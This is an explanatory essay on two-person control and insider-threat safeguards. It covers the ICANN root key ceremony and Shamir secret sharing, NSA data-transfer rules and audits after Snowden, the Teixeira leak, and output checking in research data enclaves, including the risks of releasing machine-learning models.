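The comparison in step 6 lets the participants detect a substituted file, because the second fingerprint comes from outside the room. The same check is equally important when several people approve a payment. A malicious program on the laptop could still display the correct fingerprint and secretly request an additional signature from the module, so the ceremony also depends on people inspecting the software, which ICANN publishes.

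Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says in its guide to the ceremony that the division of roles is meant to keep the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million, assuming that 5% of participants are dishonest. If each of the seven crypto officers has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.4%, well above that limit. Requiring three particular staff members to be dishonest as well reduces the chance to about one in two million.

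The security of shared custody depends heavily on the custodians being independent of one another. Walker's ring consisted of a friend, a brother and a son, each far more likely to join him than a random sailor would have been. ICANN draws its crypto officers from different countries and organizations, which makes such ties less likely but doesn't rule out a later friendship, a bribe or a threat.

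### Splitting a key into shares

Giving each of two people half the digits of a secret number is a simple but poor way to divide it, because each person has only the other half to guess, and if either loses their half, the number is lost. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a method without these defects.

The method works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder receives a different point on the line, so any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret.

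Suppose that the secret is 7 and that any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The calculation uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and wraps around at 11, as a clock wraps around at 12. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The three shares are the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which wraps around to 2
- f(3) = 16, which wraps around to 5

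If the first and second holders meet, they subtract their values to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which wraps around to 3. Moving back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The first and third holders are two steps apart, so twice the slope is 5 − 10 = −5, which wraps around to 6. The slope is again 3 and the secret again 7.

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the holder learns nothing about the secret from the share. Real systems replace 11 with an enormous number. For a threshold of M holders, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes M points to determine.

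Shamir's basic method does not detect a false share. If the third holder claims to have 6 instead of 5, the calculation gives a slope of 9 and a secret of 1, and the first holder cannot tell that this is wrong. The method also stops protecting the secret once the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls the computer they use can copy the result.

ICANN's crypto officers avoid that second problem because their cards only authorize the module to use the root key, which stays inside it, and do not contain pieces of the key. A thief with three officers' cards but no module cannot sign anything, and the cards can't produce another signature once ICANN locks the module away again.

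ICANN splits a key into shares only for disaster recovery. Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep a card at a place of their choosing. Any five cards can rebuild a key that decrypts ICANN's backup of the root key. A thief who obtained both five cards and the backup would have a permanent copy of the root key that he could use without anyone's approval. It makes sense for ICANN to require more people to recover the root key than to use it once in a filmed room.

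### When a holder is missing

A high threshold makes theft harder but makes it more likely that the honest holders will be unable to act. The figures below assume that each holder, independently of the others, is unavailable 10% of the time and has a 5% chance of being dishonest.

| Holders needed | Too few available | Enough are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
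| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |

Adding a third holder to a pair makes a lockout much less likely but nearly triples the risk of collusion. The 3-of-7 rule resists collusion nearly as well as the pair and is about a thousand times less likely to cause a lockout for lack of people. In practice, a single event can keep several holders away at once or make all their cards inaccessible.

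On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony in El Segundo, ICANN staff found that the lock on one of the two safes had failed. The crypto officers had travelled to California, but meeting the threshold of three would not have helped because nobody could reach the equipment. Locksmiths drilled into the safe, and ICANN held the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm because the ceremony was preparing signatures for the quarter that began in April. If ICANN had needed the signatures that day, the delay could have caused many computers to reject the root zone's answers.

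The drilling also shows that ICANN could reach the cards without the officers. An organization that owns the building and can hire a locksmith could drill the deposit boxes too. The officers' keys are useful mainly because they make it hard for ICANN to do this unnoticed.

Two months later the pandemic prevented most participants from travelling. ICANN had some crypto officers send their deposit-box keys to its staff in tamper-evident bags and watch the ceremony remotely. The staff then produced nine months of signatures at once so they would not have to repeat the exercise soon. For one ceremony the people who ran the facility also held the outsiders' keys, and ICANN relied on the filming and the remote witnesses to deter misuse. This was probably the right choice, but making signatures in advance means that someone who steals Verisign's corresponding keys can exploit them for longer.

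If ICANN lost all its copies of the root key, it would have to get a new one into computers all over the world. Even a planned replacement takes years. ICANN intended to make the first one in October 2017 but postponed it for a year after data suggested that a significant number of computers had not picked up the new key. It generated a second replacement key in 2023, then abandoned it when the manufacturer stopped making the hardware security modules ICANN used. ICANN created the current replacement in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and scheduled the switch for 11 October 2026. As of 7 October, the switch had not yet happened.

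### Why the ceremony would not have suited the Navy

The root key ceremony can be public because only the private key and the means of accessing it must stay secret. Outsiders can watch nearly everything and object if a bag number is wrong. The Navy could not have let strangers watch sailors load encryption machines, so its second person had to come from the same organization, and often from the same small crew. That person would know the work but might also be a friend of the first.

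A stolen root key would let someone forge answers, but doing so on a large scale would risk exposing the theft. An enemy with a stolen military key can read messages without leaving a trace, so prevention matters more for the military, which can't count on noticing the damage later.

Two-person control is harder to maintain when keys change often. ICANN holds its signing ceremony only four times a year, so it can spend hours on each one, and the participants have no other task that day. Military units change keys far more often and in many places at once. Regular replacement limits what a thief gains from one key, but two people must load each new key and two must destroy the old one, and a tired pair may take a shortcut at either step.

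ICANN can usually manage without a missing crypto officer, because four of the seven can be absent. If the only sailor on duty who knows the inner combination is ill, however, a ship may be unable to load the next key and could lose contact on that circuit. This risk makes the U.S. Air Force's exception for field conditions understandable, but the exception removes the second person when a unit may also be short of guards, safes and supervision.

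## Data transfers at the NSA after Snowden

Two-person control is harder to apply to classified networks than to a small list of keys that seldom has to move, because the networks hold millions of documents and staff often have to copy some of them between systems. Edward Snowden did this work in Hawaii as a contract system administrator for the NSA. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, by the government's count, and newspapers began publishing some of them in June 2013. The NSA then promised to require two people for work that he had been able to do alone.

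### How files leave a classified network by hand

Many classified networks have no connection to less protected ones, so someone has to carry files across on a disc or drive. A data transfer agent (DTA) is a person authorized to do this. At US defence contractors, the appointment takes three signatures, according to the *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees the contractors' security. The agent's manager makes the request, the agent accepts responsibility after training, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the classification rules. They sign once for the appointment, not for each transfer.

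DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), described the transfer itself in *Trusted Download*. It added rules for scanning and logging in its *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*. Together they give roughly this procedure:

1. An employee asks for a file, and the agent copies it into a new, empty folder so that nothing else goes with it.
2. The agent converts the file to a simple format, such as plain text or JPEG.
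3. The agent reads all of it, including hidden text, tracked changes and footnotes. With slides, the agent does this before converting them and moves every object to see what lies behind it.
4. The agent writes the file to an unused disc or drive and write-protects it. Flash drives also need a scan with an NSA tool.
5. The agent lists the contents of the disc and compares each file with the original.
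6. The agent labels the disc and logs the date, the document's subject and size, the computer, the person who wanted the file and the person who copied it.

The only method DSS considered safe was to print the file, have a knowledgeable person read the printout, and scan it into the other system. Electronic files can contain data that a reader never sees, and some older operating systems left fragments of classified data from memory in the unused space at the end of a file. People cannot read compressed archives or compiled programs directly, so DSS told users to assume they were classified.

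The DSS procedure has one "knowledgeable user" review the file, copy it and check the copy, and doesn't require a second person. The log contains the names of the person who wanted the file and the person who copied it, but has no space for anyone else who checked the contents.

DCSA's guidance for contractors, on the website of its *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, is stricter and distinguishes two-person integrity from dual authorization. Under dual authorization, only a transfer agent may write to removable media, and only the security manager or a delegate may enable writing. Two-person integrity requires both people to be present throughout. DCSA requires it only for high-to-low transfers, which move data to a less classified system, although the owner of the information can ask for more.

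This places the second person where an honest mistake would do the most damage, since an agent might overlook a secret paragraph in a file bound for an unclassified system. It protects less well against theft, because an agent who copies Secret files to a drive labelled Secret has not lowered their classification. Nobody has to watch the copying, and the agent can still leave with the drive. Snowden's official work was similar. *The NSA and Snowden* (Toxen, 2014) recounts that Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, acknowledged on television that part of the job was to move large amounts of classified data between NSA systems.

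### What the Pentagon changed after WikiLeaks

The Department of Defense had already tightened its rules after an earlier leak. In 2010 WikiLeaks published hundreds of thousands of documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied from SIPRNet, the department's network for information classified up to Secret. That November, US Cyber Command ordered the department's organizations to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet by default. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *ITA Notification* (2010) warned that unauthorized transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. The agency disabled writing on its own SIPRNet machines on 8 December and gave a single official authority over all exceptions.

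By March 2011, about 12% of SIPRNet machines could still write to removable media, according to Takai and Ferguson's testimony to a Senate committee, *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011). They said these machines operated under strict controls, "such as using designated kiosks with two-person controls." The department's monitoring software, where installed, also reported each write as it happened.

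The kiosks were an example, not a general requirement. Under a later version of the department's inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), inspectors must confirm that writing is off by default, that exceptions are specifically approved and that the site has written procedures. They must also confirm that a senior official has approved each person who may transfer data and that the security manager keeps a list of those people. None of these checks concerns a second person, so a site where agents work alone could pass.

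### What the NSA promised

In July 2013, at a security conference in Aspen, Colorado, Alexander said that the NSA would lock its server rooms and require two people to enter them. It would also require two people to write data to removable media, and would let fewer people do either. According to Fox News, Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, said at the same conference that system administrators would have to work with a colleague when using elevated access to sensitive intelligence.

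Locking the server rooms would make it harder for a lone thief to walk out with a hard disk, but it would not hinder an administrator who logs in over the network, as Snowden apparently did. Toxen saw no sign that Snowden had exploited weak physical security. Requiring a second person to be present at the drive comes much closer to addressing what he did.

### What the auditors found

Congress asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. The audit, DODIG-2016-129, is dated August 29, 2016, and a freedom-of-information request made a redacted copy public in 2017.

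The NSA had drawn up 40 measures under the name Secure the Net, and it told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors examined seven that they considered especially important for controlling people with privileged access, which lets users maintain and configure computer systems. They visited NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not pick the sites at random, so their findings don't give a failure rate for the whole agency.

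| Measure | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
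| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective |

The seven did not include the promised two-person rule for writing to removable media. In their report, the auditors checked how many people could make transfers but not whether anyone watched them do it.

Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the server rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the rooms in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors concluded that it didn't adequately oversee people and equipment inside the rooms.

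A two-person rule that applies mainly at the door is weaker if the racks inside are unlocked. Two technicians may enter together and then work in different aisles, where either could remove a disk unseen. Locking the racks would at least require a thief to get a key. No-lone zones for nuclear weapons deal with this problem by requiring the second person to be able to detect a wrong act.

The NSA's effort to reduce the number of transfer agents went worse. It did not know how many it had before the campaign, because its manually kept list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials later estimated the number but admitted that they could not substantiate the estimate. In January 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted transfer authority apply for it. By March it had received fewer applications than the estimated number of agents. It counted the difference as a reduction and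 considered the measure complete.

Suppose the NSA had estimated that it had 1,000 agents and then received 700 requests (the real figures are secret). The apparent cut of 300 might mean that 300 people had lost their authority, or that there had never been more than 700 agents. Making everyone apply was a sensible way to find out who needed the authority, and the NSA could have used the result as a baseline for later cuts. Instead, the number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months. The agency's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim was to overhaul how it identified and vetted agents, not to reduce their number, although the measure was called "Reduce the Number of Authorized DTAs."

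The NSA's figures for privileged users had similar problems. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a total from a spreadsheet that officials later told the auditors they no longer had. That summer the NSA removed privileged access from only an arbitrary group of users and made them justify getting it back. The number of privileged users grew once people began to re-enrol.

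The redactions cover the numbers of agents and privileged users, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increases were. They also cover most of the recommendations and part of the definition of two-person access. The public can read that it requires two authorized people, but not whether they must stay together once inside. The unlocked racks, the missing records and the direction of the trends are in the released text.

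Schneier (2017), in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, quoted the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that someone at the NSA had made the missing records unavailable or that an adversary had sabotaged them, though she allowed that they might never have existed. The released text offers no evidence of sabotage, and neglect is a simpler explanation for the loss of lists kept by hand. Neglect would still have been serious, because after the leak the NSA could not reliably identify who else had the kind of access Snowden had used.

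### The NSA's reply

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to some of the criticism. The auditors had written that the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, asked them to describe the approach as tactical and reactionary instead, because the NSA had urgently needed to limit the danger from insiders. He also thought the report implied that the agency could eliminate insider risk, which he said was not feasible. In a covering memorandum, he called the progress since the leak "a good news story."

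The auditors accepted that the response had been tactical and reactionary, and that nobody could remove all insider risk. They still thought the NSA should have had a strategy and could have done more, and they left the report unchanged.

The auditors' argument is stronger. Urgency was a good reason to remove access immediately, as the NSA did in the summer of 2013, but it doesn't adequately explain why the agency kept approving more transfer agents until March 2015 or waited until April 2016, nearly three years after the leak, to assess the risks to its systems. The point about eliminating risk is true but doesn't answer the complaint that the NSA had reported unfinished measures as complete.

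### Later audits

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The inspector general listed this among its significant outstanding recommendations. Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism, along with problems in scanning removable media.

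Six years after Alexander's announcement, the NSA had still not satisfied its own inspector general that it was following the two-person rule. The reports don't establish that the rule was failing everywhere, and the 2019 criticism may partly repeat the older finding. But a door that opens only for two people is one of the easier forms of two-person control to inspect. It is harder to check afterwards whether two people attended each transfer, because their attendance leaves much less evidence than an unlocked rack does.

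Reducing the need for manual transfers may work better than supervising them. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, announced that it had approval to use an automated route between unclassified and classified systems. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization* (Mohseni, 2025) presents the route mainly as a faster alternative to burning CDs for software developers. It could also improve security, since an organization that makes fewer manual transfers needs fewer people who can write to a disc. The people who configure the automated route would need similar supervision.

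### Would a second administrator have stopped Snowden?

Toxen, a computer-security specialist, argues that the NSA could have prevented Snowden's theft with methods that had been available for decades. He points to the Orange Book, a standard for secure computers that the NSA created in the 1980s. As he describes it, one administrator adds a change, such as a new user account, to a queue. The change takes effect only after a second administrator, who can't initiate changes, approves it.

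He also proposes protecting transfers with public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a file with a person's public key but only that person's private key can decrypt it. Suppose Snowden has to carry files from one computer to another. The only program that can write to his drive makes him choose a colleague, whom Toxen calls Julia, and encrypts the files with her public key. At the destination, another program moves the files to Julia's account, where she decrypts them with her passphrase and either a fingerprint or a badge. If Snowden takes the drive home, he can't read the files.

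Toxen is right that two-person authorization was not a new idea. The NSA's own field had used it for cryptographic keys, and Takai and Ferguson told the Senate about two-person kiosks 17 months before Snowden began taking documents. The Orange Book supports his point less than he suggests. Its higher levels require computers to support separate operator and administrator roles, which is separation of duties rather than two-person approval.

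It is less certain that a second administrator's approval would have stopped Snowden. If the government's total is right, he took an average of roughly 5,000 documents a day. A colleague who spent only ten seconds on each would have needed more than 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, so she could not have reviewed the contents properly. Large transfers were part of his job, so she would have had to know his tasks well to notice that he was copying more than they required.

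Toxen writes that Snowden tricked at least one NSA employee into revealing a password, and that he used the accounts of senior officials to reach documents above his own clearance. Snowden has denied tricking his co-workers. If Toxen's account is correct, Snowden could also have used these methods to fake an approval that required only a colleague's password. A fingerprint check would have helped, provided that Snowden didn't administer the system that stored the fingerprints.

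Encryption is the stronger part of Toxen's proposal because it works even if the colleague notices nothing. But it protects the files only if the person carrying them has no administrator access to the computers at either end. Snowden was an administrator, so the NSA would have had to divide up his job before the encryption could protect anything. Even then he could have photographed a screen, much as Walker photographed key lists, though he would have taken far fewer documents.

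Toxen estimates that a second set of system administrators would have added about 1% to the NSA's payroll, since about 1,000 of its roughly 80,000 employees and contractors were system administrators. That cost is small compared with the damage he describes, but it doesn't include the time administrators would spend waiting for a partner or the difficulty of finding partners who understand the work. The NSA instead planned to eliminate 90% of its system administrators by automating their work. This would reduce the number of people who could steal documents, but also the number who could check one another.

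### The colleagues who noticed Jack Teixeira

Controls on discs and drives do not stop someone from stealing printed documents. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news website. Records showing that only six people had printed the report helped investigators identify her quickly but did not prevent the leak.

Jack Teixeira, a young airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked secrets for much longer. Starting in 2022, he shared them in online chat groups, first by typing out what he had read and later by posting photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

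In a report released that December, the Air Force's inspector general concluded that Teixeira had acted alone, but that several people in his unit had seen warning signs. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and superiors told him to stop. The next month he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. Between them, three people in his supervisory chain knew of as many as four incidents.

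Security officials learned some of this, but the people who knew most did not report all of it. According to the inspector general, some withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. If any of them had come forward, the officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and ended the leak several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Nobody in the unit had to approve what Teixeira printed, and the unit had no controls to monitor print jobs. He worked on a night shift of three people, who sometimes spent hours alone in different parts of the building. The unit also encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, which made it harder to tell curiosity from misconduct.

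Teixeira's colleagues knew enough to recognize that something was wrong, as a good second person must, but they had no routine way to act on it. Reporting a colleague to security can end his career, so it is tempting to warn him instead. If each print job had needed a second person's approval, a colleague could have refused one without accusing Teixeira of anything. He might still have found someone willing to approve it, and the requirement would not have stopped him from memorizing what he read or taking notes on it.

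Searching people as they leave can also catch stolen paper documents. In 2025 the Department of the Air Force told commanders to hold random inspections at least once a quarter at the entrances and exits of vaults and other rooms with significant amounts of classified information. One inspection a quarter would provide little protection. A quarter has about 65 working days, so someone who carried documents out on a single day would have a 1.5% chance of meeting the inspectors. Someone who carried them out on 20 days would have about a 31% chance, and most of the documents might already be gone by then.

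## Checking results before they leave research data enclaves

Research data enclaves, usually called trusted research environments in Britain, let researchers analyse confidential health, tax or census records inside a protected computing environment. Researchers may take out only results, such as tables and charts, that output checkers have approved. Because so little leaves the enclave, the checkers have far less to read than a colleague reviewing Snowden's transfers, who would have had thousands of documents a day.

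A table of patient numbers contains no names, but it can still reveal one person's diagnosis if the researcher hasn't prepared it carefully.

### How a table leaves OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying patients' health records. Researchers never handle the records directly. They write an analysis, the platform runs it, and they see the resulting tables on a secure server. Suppose a researcher has counted the patients with a rare disease in four regions and wants to send the table to a co-author.

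OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* tells researchers to remove every count of seven or less from a table and round the rest before asking to release it. The researcher then fills in a request explaining what the table shows and what she did to protect patients. She cannot change the file after submitting the request.

Two trained checkers review the table separately in a program called Airlock. According to OpenSAFELY's *Review a request*, each can read the code behind the table and votes to approve it or request changes, with a comment giving the reason. They see the combined decision only after both have submitted their reviews. If they disagree, they discuss the table until they agree on whether it needs changes. If the researcher then alters the file, Airlock cancels the earlier votes and both checkers must review it again.

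Even trained checkers cannot review their own requests, according to OpenSAFELY's *Workflow and permissions*. This matters because the checkers are all researchers who use the platform themselves, as the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) explains. When both checkers have approved the table, one of them releases it to a website where project members can download it. After that, nobody can withdraw the file through Airlock, and OpenSAFELY refers anyone who needs to withdraw it to its instructions for reporting a data breach.

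Airlock keeps an audit record that includes the checkers' requests for changes and the researcher's replies, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). A checker may return a request early so that the researcher can fix an obvious mistake, and Airlock then deletes the comments from that round and resets the votes. This saves time but may discard evidence of what the first checker found, which would leave a gap in the audit record.

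The two checkers are independent, but both start from the researcher's explanation. OpenSAFELY warns that researchers quite often describe a method of removing small counts and then apply it incorrectly. Two checkers who trust the description could both miss the error, so their misses are probably somewhat correlated.

### Who else requires two people

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, one of Britain's largest enclaves. Two independent checkers must manually review every output there, according to *SOAR*, which describes an ONS trial. *SOAR* comes from DARE UK, a national programme that funds research data infrastructure.

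The UK Data Service, a national data archive, also has two people check results from its SecureLab. The University of Essex describes an examination "by two trained members of Service staff" but doesn't say whether the second sees the first one's verdict. *Operations in Output checking*, a guide for the field, recommends "four-eyes sequential checking", in which one person checks after the other, so the first verdict could easily influence the second.

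Genomics England, which holds patients' genetic data, doesn't always require a second approval. According to its *How we process your application to import and export data*, the Airlock Team can decide some requests alone and refers others to a committee of six, at least two of whom must approve.

### What the checkers look for

The researcher's table might look like this. In the first version, she has removed the small count for the East but left the other figures exact. In the second, she has also rounded the other figures to the nearest five.

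| Region | Small count removed | Also rounded |
|---|---|---|
| North | 41 | 40 |
| South | 26 | 25 |
| East | removed | removed |
| West | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 90 |

Anyone can recover the missing figure in the first version, because 88 − 41 − 26 − 18 = 3. The same subtraction in the second version gives 5, which is wrong. Each rounded figure could be off by as much as two, so the true count could be from 0 to 13. Readers already know that the count is seven or less because it was removed, so the subtraction tells them nothing new.

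Rounding fails if the researcher then calculates percentages from the exact figures. If she reports that 3.4% of the patients live in the East, a reader can multiply that by the rounded total of 90 and get almost exactly 3. OpenSAFELY says this is a common mistake.

Subtracting a count in one table from a count in another can also reveal a small group. Suppose one table counts 1,204 patients aged 16 and over, and a later one counts 1,202 aged 18 and over. Both numbers are large, but together they show that two patients are 16 or 17. A checker can notice this only if she knows about the earlier table, so OpenSAFELY asks researchers to explain how a new version differs from one it has already reviewed. The problem is harder to catch when two projects study the same records and different people check their results.

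Extreme values are risky because the highest income in a dataset is one person's income. Averages can be risky too. If a region has only two steelmakers, each can work out the other's sales from the average and its own figure.

A fitted statistical model can also reveal the data used to fit it. For example, a straight line fitted to two people's ages and incomes passes exactly through both points. The Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2025), which covers health and social care data in Northern Ireland, therefore requires models to have more than ten degrees of freedom, which roughly means over ten more observations than quantities estimated. A correlation must be based on at least ten people or other units and may not equal exactly −1, 0 or 1. At 1 or −1, all the points lie on a line, so someone who knows the line and one of a person's values can calculate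 the other.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Thresholds like these are easy to apply, but they don't distinguish harmless numbers from harmful ones. A rule against small counts would block a table showing that three hospitals closed last year, which is public knowledge, but allow the two tables that expose the 16- and 17-year-olds.

OpenSAFELY uses a principles-based approach, which starts from similar rules but lets checkers treat them as guidelines and consider the context. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) acknowledges that this takes longer and requires specialist training, but argues that it can make better use of the data. *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, a paper on managing output checking, argues that the principles-based approach suits both researchers and the agencies that hold the data better than fixed rules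 do.

Judgement is better than a fixed limit at catching subtraction between tables, but a researcher can argue with it. The checkers' training course covers how to respond when someone is unhappy about a rejection, which suggests that this happens fairly often. A fixed limit is easier for a junior checker to defend against an impatient professor. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* sets some fixed limits on file type, file size and the number of rows in a table.

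### How much work it is, and how often it fails

OpenSAFELY received 447 requests for output checks between July 2021 and October 2022, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). The monthly number grew from fewer than ten to more than 40. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. Reviewers timed 75 of the reviews, of which about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour.

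A checker who spends ten minutes on five files has two minutes for each, which is enough to notice an unrounded count but probably not to compare a table with everything the project has already released.

Larger services have struggled to keep up. The ONS adopted a single level of clearance in 2024 to speed up releases, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). In its undated notice *Service updates*, the ONS apologized to researchers for continuing delays and blamed high demand.

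OpenSAFELY has also published its main reasons for rejecting files. Unrounded counts account for about 30% of rejections, poor explanations for 25%, and small counts that weren't removed properly for 20%. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types account for about 10% each. These figures are only shares of rejections, so they don't show how often OpenSAFELY's checkers reject a file. The Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) similarly warns that the service will reject any output that isn't easy to understand.

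There is even less evidence on what the checkers miss. The Bennett Institute's figures cover volume and speed, and there seems to be no published error rate for any British enclave. A guide from the ADRN, a former network for research on government records, refers to many years of experience "with very few problems". The low number of known problems may partly reflect how little anyone looks for them, since a table that reveals someone's diagnosis can sit in a journal for years unnoticed.

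OpenSAFELY could estimate its error rate from the votes it already collects. Suppose that over a year one group of checkers finds 40 problems, a second group checking the same files finds 35, and 28 problems appear on both lists. The second group has found 28 of the first group's 40, or 70%. If it found 70% of all problems, there were 50 in total, since 35 is 70% of 50. Together the groups found 47, so both missed about three. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to miss the same problems, but it would still be more useful than having no estimate.

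### What happened at UK Biobank without a check

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2024 it required most researchers to work on its own online platform, where they could download their results but were not supposed to download data about individual participants. It had no output checkers to enforce this rule. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site.

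UK Biobank (2026) found three such listings, although it believes nobody bought data through them. The data did not include names or addresses. The institutions involved said that in two cases, people who weren't registered on a project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the institutions said. It closed the platform and decided not to reopen it without output checks.

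The closure of UK Biobank's research platform affected more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. UK Biobank told researchers in a notice, *UKB-RAP*, that it planned to reopen in stages from September without downloads, introduce manual checking with limited capacity later in the year, and automate the checking by early 2027.

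UK Biobank's report says that once output checking is in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". That is roughly right for crude thefts. A limit on the number of rows would block a table with a row for each of 500,000 people, even without a human checker. It wouldn't stop a thief who divided the data into many small files that looked like results. A human checker might notice the pattern if they saw enough of the requests.

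### Letting software take the first look

Using two expert checkers is a significant expense for enclaves and can create a bottleneck for researchers, according to DARE UK's *SACRO Public Involvement and Engagement Final Report* (2023). The University of the West of England led the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO) project in 2023 to relieve that bottleneck. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, lists contributors from several British universities and data services.

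Researchers prepare their analysis in the usual way, and a software package called ACRO tests each table or model for common risks as they produce it. Checkers then open the results in a viewer. DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) shows how the viewer highlights the problem cells in a table and recommends a decision. A checker can override the recommendation but has to explain why in a comment, which leaves a better record than a bare approval. Accepting the recommendation requires no comment, so a checker can still do it without looking at the results.

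*A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), a paper on the tools, calls earlier automatic systems "strict and brittle" and says they could not handle subtraction between tables. This is partly why SACRO leaves the final decision to people.

The ONS began testing the software in its own enclave in early 2025, with £46,760 from DARE UK. One aim was to compare how well the software and the existing manual process identified risks. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reported that the ONS had installed the Python version and the viewer but had found compatibility problems with Stata and R, two other widely used statistical programs. If the software supports only some researchers, checkers have to run two systems.

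DARE UK announced the final reports of six trials, including this one, in 2026. The findings it highlighted were general ones about cooperation, governance and trust, and did not include how many risks the software caught or missed. A larger trial at the UK Data Service began in September 2025 with £313,441 in funding and was still under way in mid-2026. According to DARE UK's *SOCRATES*, this trial will produce evidence on whether the software can speed up the work without weakening security.

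### Releasing trained models

A checker can look for patient data in a table by reading it, but nobody can do that with a machine-learning model containing ten million numbers. Some kinds of model do contain patient data. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by comparing a new patient with stored records, so anyone who copies the model also copies the records. A support vector machine keeps some of its training records, and a decision tree can have a branch that describes a single patient.

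Other models reveal information less directly. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, and someone who already has a neighbour's medical details enters them into it. Models often make more confident predictions for records in their training data, so an unusually confident prediction would suggest that the neighbour was one of the patients and has HIV. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

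Checkers need software to test whether a machine-learning model is risky to release. In *SACRO* (2023), Smith, Preen and colleagues describe tools that the project developed with machine-learning researchers. One package, SACRO-ML, runs simulated attacks on a model before release and warns researchers about risky settings. Some of the team have since produced a practical guide for enclaves and a framework called RELEASE-AI, which they presented in October 2025.

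A model that passes these tests isn't necessarily safe, since someone may invent a better attack after its release, when the enclave can't recall the copies. The enclave could instead keep the model inside and let outsiders send it questions, although enough questions can also reveal training data. Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, especially for rare conditions, which may be what the researchers wanted to study.

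Deliberate theft is even harder to detect. A computer typically stores each number in a model as four bytes, and changing the last byte hardly affects the model's predictions. A thief could replace the last byte of each number with stolen data, which in a model with ten million numbers would hide ten megabytes, or 20 bytes for every participant in UK Biobank. Two checkers who tested the model's predictions would have no reason to object. Rounding the numbers before release would erase data hidden in the last byte, but a thief willing to accept a less accurate model could use the other bytes.

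### One checker with software, or two people

There is a good case for replacing one checker with software for ordinary tables. Unrounded counts, small counts that weren't properly removed and unsupported file types make up about 60% of OpenSAFELY's rejections, and software could detect most of these. Software also makes different mistakes from a person. Suppose a checker misses 10% of problems and the software independently misses 20%. Together they miss 2%, while two people who each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5%. A less accurate second check can therefore be more useful if it fails in different cases.

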